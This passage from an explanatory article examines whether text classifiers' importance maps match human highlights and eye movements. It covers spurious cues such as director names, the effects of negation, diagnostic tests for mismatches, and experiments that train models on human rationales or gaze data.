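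Even good highlights are only one of several possible selections. In full film reviews, people highlighted 82 words on average. When Carton and colleagues removed highlighted words at random, RoBERTa's confidence fell only slowly, so the remaining words could substitute for the removed ones. The same was true of the other two datasets with single texts, but in sentence pairs and reading comprehension, the highlighted words depended more on one another.

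### The director's name

Whether a cue is wrong evidence can depend on where the model will be used. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) discusses a film-review classifier that associates "Spielberg" with praise because many of Steven Spielberg's films received good reviews. The name doesn't express an opinion, so a reader probably wouldn't highlight it.

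Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, but 80 percent of those that mention a particular director are positive. The name is then four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so it multiplies the odds of "positive" by 4. If a review's other words favour neither label, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80. This estimate is sound if future reviews resemble the training data, because about 80 percent of such reviews will be positive. A classifier that ignored the name would give each label a probability of 0.50.

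Now the director makes a bad film, and only 20 percent of its reviews are positive. The name should divide the odds by 4, but the classifier still multiplies them by 4.

| Probability of "positive" | Other words alone | Classifier's output | Correct for the new film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm review | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mildly negative review | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Strongly negative review | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

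The classifier still gets the strongly negative review right, but it now labels the mildly negative one positive. The mistakes occur mostly in reviews whose other words give only weak evidence.

Someone who sorts a mixed stream of reviews, mostly about the director's successful films, might accept this. In the actor experiment, a name that agreed with the review raised GPT-2's accuracy by about 15 points, and a name that contradicted it lowered accuracy by about 33. Using the names would raise accuracy on average if they agreed with the reviews more than 69 percent of the time. Wang and Culotta found a similar trade-off. When they removed words that were probably misleading, performance (measured by AUC) fell by about 0.2 on film-review sentences where those words had pointed to the right label, and rose by up to 0.2 where they had pointed to the wrong one. The words had pointed to the right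 label in more of the sentences, so overall performance gradually declined.

But for a studio that wants to know how critics received the new film, the name is misleading even if it makes the classifier more accurate across all films, because it mixes the reception of older films into the result. Collecting more reviews won't help, since the name shifts the prediction for every review that mentions it in the same direction. Such errors can also harm particular people. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that associates the word "gay" with toxic comments. If a website used this classifier to delete comments, some people could have harmless comments removed for containing the word, even if the classifier were accurate on average.

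Wang and Culotta asked two annotators to judge whether each word would determine the label if everything else stayed the same, and the annotators agreed on about 96 percent of the words. This is the right test for someone who wants to know what a reviewer wrote, but a word that fails it can still help predict the rating.

### When a person and a model both mark "good"

A model can focus on the same words as people and still rely on the wrong evidence, because an importance map shows which words mattered but usually not how the model combined them. In the sentence "The food was not good and the service was terrible," a person might highlight "good" and "terrible" as the two judgements. A simple classifier gives "good" a score of +1, "terrible" −3 and every other word 0, then turns the sum into a probability. The sum is −2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.12 and the classifier correctly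 labels the sentence negative. If the map ignores the sign of the scores, as the L2 norm does, its top two words are the ones the person highlighted and the Jaccard overlap is 1, even though the classifier ignored "not" and counted "good" as positive evidence.

The classifier nevertheless counted "good" as praise. Given only "The food was not good", it computes a sum of +1 and a probability of 0.73, and labels the sentence positive. Comparing highlights could not have revealed this, because the person and the model marked the same words and chose the same label.

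Judging real reviews by such adjectives alone is unreliable. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) describes about 6,000 IMDB reviews that contain words from only one of two lists, positive words such as "good" and "great" or negative words such as "bad" and "awful". The words matched the review's label in only 67 percent of these reviews. Negation could explain some of the mismatches, and a reviewer may also praise the acting in a film they disliked.

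Deleting "not" and watching the output isn't a sufficient test either, because a classifier can react to the negation and still get the label wrong. If the simple classifier gave "not" a score of −0.5, the probability of a positive label for "The food was not good" would be 0.62, and deleting "not" would raise it to 0.73. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports something similar for six language models that complete short prompts. Their outputs were highly sensitive to negation, with a score above 95 percent, but the models were right much less often with negation than without it, when they were right at least 89 percent of the time. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the label is correct on negated texts.

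### How to tell the four readings apart

When a model's map and a person's highlights differ, four tests can help find the reason. The tests that take the least work are best done first, because they may make the others unnecessary.

Interpreting a mismatch starts with the human ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other. If the model agrees with people almost that much, there is little mismatch to explain. If it agrees with them far less, something about the model or its map needs explaining. If people hardly agree with one another, several sets of words may support the label, or the highlighting instructions may have been unclear.

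Next, one could collect a second human record, either by asking new people to mark all the evidence instead of just enough to justify the label, or by measuring how often readers return to each word, controlling for word length and frequency. If the words that score highly in the model's map appear in the new record, the original highlights were probably incomplete. Their absence would be weaker evidence that people ignored them, because every human record leaves something out.

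Deleting words can test whether the map shows what the model used. The test removes the words that the map scores highly but nobody highlighted, and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random words of similar kinds. If the output changes no more than it does for the random words, the map is probably wrong about what the model used. The test should remove words that duplicate one another both together and singly, because each may seem unimportant while the other is still there. A clear effect shows that the output depends on the deleted words, although part of it may come from the oddness of the altered text.

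The final test is to reverse the suspected cue, in this case by putting the director's name into negative reviews and the name of a director with poor reviews into positive ones. As in the actor experiment, a neutral name should serve as a control, to separate the effect of the particular name from the effect of changing the text. New readers should label the edited reviews, since an edit can accidentally change the meaning. In a check of 100 texts that GPT-4o had edited for Ravuru and Srivastava, six no longer had the correct label.

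If changing the name doesn't change readers' labels but lowers the model's accuracy, the model is using the name as a shortcut. If accuracy holds, the model may still give the name some weight, but not enough to outweigh better evidence. Some cues can't be reversed without changing the opinion. A reviewer who writes "I won't be back" instead of "I'll be back" is expressing a different opinion of the restaurant, so a model that responds to the change is using valid evidence, even if nobody highlighted the phrase.

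| Test | Outcome | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | The model agrees with a person about as well as another person does | Little or no mismatch |
| Second human record | The new record includes the words that the model's map favours | The original human record was incomplete |
| Deletion | Removing the map's top words has no more effect than removing random ones | The map misreports what the model used |
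| Reversed cue | Readers keep the original label, and the model's accuracy falls | The model uses a shortcut |
| Reversed cue | The model stays accurate, or the correct label changes with the cue and the model follows | The model uses different but valid evidence |

The reversal test doesn't need many texts if the effect is large. Suppose that swapping the names in 200 reviews changes 60 of the model's labels, 46 towards the label that usually goes with the new name and 14 away from it. If the names had no systematic effect, the two counts should be about equal, and their difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$. The difference of 32 is about four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

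More than one reading can be true of the same model. For example, its map may correctly show a shortcut but miss some other words that the model used. The reversal test also covers only the cues that someone thought to reverse. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) looks for candidates by comparing the words that receive high attention in film reviews with those in Yelp reviews, and then asks three people whether each suspicious word determines the sentiment. A search like this starts from single words, so it would probably miss a shortcut such as formal style, which would need its own test.

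## What happens when a model is trained to focus where people do?

The tests so far examine models after training. Researchers can also train a model to bring its importance map closer to the words that people highlight or look at. If people focus on better evidence, this should make the model more accurate, or at least more reliable when the data change. It should have little effect, or even do harm, if the model was already using different but valid evidence.

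Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced the method in 2007. They asked annotators to highlight the text that supported a label, and used the highlights on a smaller set of training data to improve sentiment classification, according to *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Their classifier was linear, meaning it gave each word a weight and added the weights up, and the highlights constrained those weights. Highlights are probably most useful when there are few examples, because such a classifier can then easily give weight to a word that appears mostly in positive reviews by chance.

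### Adding a penalty for looking elsewhere

Ordinary training lowers a label loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. To train on human maps as well, researchers add a second loss that grows as the model's map moves away from the human one:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{map}}, \qquad L_{\text{map}} = -\sum_i h_i \ln m_i .$$

$h_i$ and $m_i$ are again the human and model scores for word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map loss. This loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the human map, so lowering one also lowers the other.

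In the sentence about the slow waiter, the person highlighted "food" and "wonderful", so each gets a human score of 0.5. The model's attention weights for them are 0.09 and 0.45, which makes the map loss 1.60. The label loss is only 0.36, because the model already gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. The slope of the map loss with respect to a word's raw attention score is $m_i - h_i$. The map loss therefore pushes the score for "food" up strongly (slope −0.41) and the score for "wonderful" up slightly (−0.05). It pushes the scores for "slow" (0.17) and "but" (0.14) down, even though attention to "but" is useful.

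A penalty on attention weights also doesn't control which words the output depends on. Because hidden states mix words, a network can put its weight on the position of "wonderful" and still use "but". A penalty on gradients acts on the output more directly. A simple version adds up the squared slopes for the unhighlighted words,

$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_{i \in U} g_i^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to word $i$. But a network can have a slope of zero at a word and still depend on it, as the flat function in the first section did. *What to Learn, and How* reports that earlier attempts of both kinds generally failed to raise accuracy significantly.

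### Highlights for hate speech

Mathew and colleagues collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If they labelled a post hateful or offensive, they also highlighted the words that justified the label. On average, they highlighted about 5 of a post's 23 words.

Mathew and colleagues averaged each post's highlights and used a softmax to turn them into target attention weights. In a nine-word post where everyone marked the same two words, a plain softmax would give those words only 0.22 each and the others 0.08 each. Dividing the highlight scores by a temperature of 0.2 first would raise the two weights to 0.49 each. The researchers tuned this temperature. In posts labeled normal, they gave every word the same target weight.

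The experiments used a bidirectional recurrent network and BERT, each trained with and without the attention penalty. In BERT, the penalty applied to the summary position's attention in the last layer. The explanation scores below are for attention maps.

| | Recurrent, labels only | Recurrent, with highlights | BERT, labels only | BERT, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
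| Token F1 with human highlights | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| AUC, toxic against normal posts about a group | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| AUC, normal posts about a group against toxic posts that don't mention it | 0.662 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.745 |

Accuracy rose by 0.008 for both networks, or about 15 of the roughly 1,920 test posts. If two versions of a network differed in correctness on 200 posts, chance would produce a gap of about 14 posts (one standard deviation). The labels are also uncertain. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels from this dataset, and two researchers who reviewed the disagreements judged 335 of those labels problematic.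 That is 17 percent of the test set, not counting any problematic labels that the model agreed with.

The recurrent network's attention moved much closer to the highlights, as intended, but its sufficiency got slightly worse. BERT's attention moved further from the highlights and became less faithful on both measures. It's hard to say why, but it may be because Mathew and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for classification performance rather than the match with people. BERT may also have spread its attention evenly over some toxic posts, as it was trained to do for normal ones.

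The last two rows of the table measure bias. Each combines the scores for ten groups and gives the most weight to the worst. The final row covers the mistake described earlier, where a classifier flags a harmless comment because it mentions a group. Training with highlights raised BERT's score on that row but lowered the recurrent network's, although Mathew and colleagues write that every bias measure improved. BERT gained 0.045 and 0.036 on the two rows, more than it gained in accuracy, and these gains are the best sign in this study that a model learned something useful from highlights.

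Even those gains may not depend on which words people marked. The training target is concentrated on the marked words in toxic posts and spread evenly across the words in normal ones, so the penalty gives the network the label a second time. Giving each toxic post the highlights from another toxic post would keep this label signal but remove the information about which words people marked in that post. If the bias scores still improved, that information would not be the reason.

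*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) treats choosing $\lambda$ as a problem with several objectives. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a different model, and a model can be discarded only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are accuracy and token F1, the recurrent network trained on highlights replaces the ordinary one. Neither BERT model replaces the other, because training on highlights raises accuracy by 0.008 but lowers token F1 by 0.086.

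### Which highlights help?

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan used a stricter design, the select-then-classify approach from the Yelp study. One BERT selected the words and a second chose the label. They compared a version whose selector learned only from the labels with one whose selector also learned from highlights.

| | Reading comprehension | Claim checking | Sentence pairs |
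|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%): | | | |
| Ordinary BERT, full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selection learned from labels | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Selection learned from highlights | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best adjusted version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Token F1 with human highlights (%): | | | |
| Selection learned from labels | 22.2 | 22.6 | 40.6 |
| Selection learned from highlights | 46.5 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
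| Best adjusted version | 57.1 | 81.2 | 59.6 |

On reading comprehension, training a model on people's highlights doubled its match with people but did not change its accuracy. On sentence pairs, the match rose by 18 points and accuracy fell by about one point. A model's selections can therefore become much more like people's without the model getting better at the task.

The highlights did contain useful information. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan gave an ordinary BERT only the sentences that people had marked for reading comprehension, its accuracy rose from 68 to 74 percent. Of the 26 percent of questions it still got wrong, it answered 27 percent correctly when given the full text. By these figures, using only the highlights corrected about 13 percent of all answers and introduced errors in about 7 percent.

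Missing words did more damage than extra ones. The highlights kept their advantage over the full text until the researchers had removed about 40 percent of the marked words, while adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. An ordinary map loss penalises both errors equally, so the adjusted versions penalised missed words more heavily, selected whole sentences, or marked the selected words with a tag and left the rest of the text visible. All three adjustments helped on reading comprehension. Skipping the highlights that led BERT to a wrong answer did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left too little to learn from.

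The best versions beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on reading comprehension and 1.3 on claim checking, both statistically significant gains. Picking the best of 72 variants makes these gains look somewhat larger than they are. The gain of 0.4 on sentence pairs isn't significant. Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that people's highlights in the sentence pairs are too idiosyncratic to help.

The gains also came with a weaker link between the selection and the label, because both winning versions used tags. The second BERT therefore received the whole text and could ignore the selection. All three tasks pair a text with a question or claim, and the researchers note that highlights may be less useful in sentiment classification, where the evidence is often scattered and redundant.

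### Training on eye movements

Readers produce gaze data just by reading, so nobody has to mark anything. Zhao and colleagues describe four ways a model can use this data. It can learn to match its attention to gaze, replace its attention with gaze or combine the two, take gaze as an extra input, or predict gaze as a second task. They cite *Sequence Classification with Human Attention* (Barrett, Bingel and colleagues, 2018) among the studies in which eye-tracking data improved a language model.

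Zhao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier to also predict one eye-tracking measure. Its F1 score rose from 65.9 percent to 66.7–68.7 percent on ZuCo and from 79.1 percent to 79.9–80.4 percent on ETSA-II. Its attention also moved closer to people's gaze. They conclude that eye movements correct mistakes in the model's attention.

The test sets have only about 400 sentences each, so the largest gain comes to about 11 sentences. Zhao and colleagues also used the eye-tracking sentences as the test sets, and don't say which sentences the gaze data used in training came from. If the two overlapped, the classifier had already processed some of the test sentences. Rereading time, which depends most on the reader's goal, gave the smallest gain on ZuCo and the second smallest on ETSA-II. If the benefit came from what readers found relevant, one would expect rereading time to give a large gain.

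A second task can also improve a network just by making it harder to memorise the training labels. To rule this out, one could train the same network on gaze from other sentences. One could also train it to predict artificial reading times computed from word length and frequency. If real gaze helped more than gaze from other sentences but no more than the artificial times, the network would have learned which words are long or rare, which it could learn without eye-tracking data.

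### Shuffled gaze in an image study

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) included a shuffled control, but for images and charts. The researchers tracked people's eyes as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched pictures. They then gave a large model each picture, its question and the list of fixations, and the model wrote reasoning in which every step named a location in the picture. They trained a smaller model with 8 billion parameters on this reasoning.

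They measured how well the smaller model's locations predicted where people looked, using information gain over a uniform map, in bits per fixation. A score of 1 means that human fixations were typically twice as likely under the model as under the uniform map.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match with gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 |
| Reasoning written without gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 |
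| A step for every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled across examples | 55.8 | 0.01 |
| A step for some of the fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 |
| Fixations as suggestions only | 65.3 | 0.84 |

Shuffling gave each picture the fixations from another one. This kept the format and amount of training the same and removed only the connection between the gaze and the picture. The model's focus no longer matched people's, but its accuracy stayed at about 56 percent. Although the averages were nearly equal, training on real gaze did 1.7 points better than training on shuffled gaze on counting and 1.7 points worse on search.

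The model trained with fixations as suggestions is 9.8 points more accurate than the original and matches people much better. But training on reasoning written without gaze gives 8.7 of those points, so most of the gain can't be credited to gaze. After further training that rewarded correct answers, both models reached 68.8 percent, and the remaining 1.1-point difference disappeared. Sarch and colleagues didn't report a shuffled version of the suggestions, so even the 1.1 points may not come from where people looked.

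Gaze may still contain useful information. Writing a step for every fixation lowered accuracy by about 8 points compared with reasoning written without gaze, which could have hidden a benefit. Gaze also improved how often the model's reasoning steps pointed to the right place. After the further training, the model trained with suggestions named a location on or near the right object in 84 percent of the steps that another language model checked, compared with 80 percent without gaze.

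*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, using videos recorded by head-mounted cameras. Its models describe what the wearer is doing or will do next, and are trained with a KL penalty that pulls their attention towards the wearer's gaze. For predictions two seconds ahead, the similarity between one model's descriptions and the reference descriptions rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell within human gaze rose from 42 to 68 percent. Pani and Yang call this alignment a key factor behind the improvement.

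Two controls ruled out some other explanations. Extra attention layers without gaze reached only 0.67, and the same design with $\lambda$ set to zero reached 0.63. But neither control shows whether the gaze had to belong to that video, which could be tested with shuffled gaze or a map that always favours the centre of the picture. Two other results suggest that accurate human gaze isn't the whole explanation. Gaze from a single moment gave 0.65, no better than no gaze at all, while gaze combined over 200 milliseconds gave the full gain. On another benchmark, gaze predicted by a separate program improved the results without any human recordings for those videos.

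The task may explain much of the difference between the two studies. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so the wearer's gaze partly reveals the next action that the model has to predict. A reader's gaze reveals much less about whether a review is positive.

### More accurate, more robust or only more human-looking?

The evidence for text best supports the last of these three outcomes. Training on human maps usually makes a model's map more like a human one, though it didn't for BERT on hate speech. Accuracy clearly improved only where a few sentences in a long document contained the answer, and only after Carton, Kanoria and Tan adjusted the method. In that case, some of the original mismatch probably arose because the model had missed relevant evidence.

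Better results on changed data would be the most relevant evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts, but none of these text experiments reverses a cue to test for this. The bias scores for hate speech come closest, but they are calculated on subsets of the ordinary test set. Pani and Yang tested their models on a second video dataset without further training, and most of the gain remained.

Accuracy on ordinary data can fall even when the training works. If training on people's highlights stopped the film classifier from using the director's name, it would now label the mildly negative review of the bad film correctly, but it would lose a cue that usually pointed to the right label.

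A fair experiment would train one classifier on labels alone, a second on labels and people's highlights, and a third on labels and highlights shuffled among reviews with the same label. It would then test all three on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the names swapped. If only the classifier trained with real highlights stayed accurate after the swap, people's choice of words would be the likely reason. If the one trained with shuffled highlights did equally well, the penalty alone would be enough to explain the improvement, perhaps because it stops the classifier from relying too heavily on any one word.
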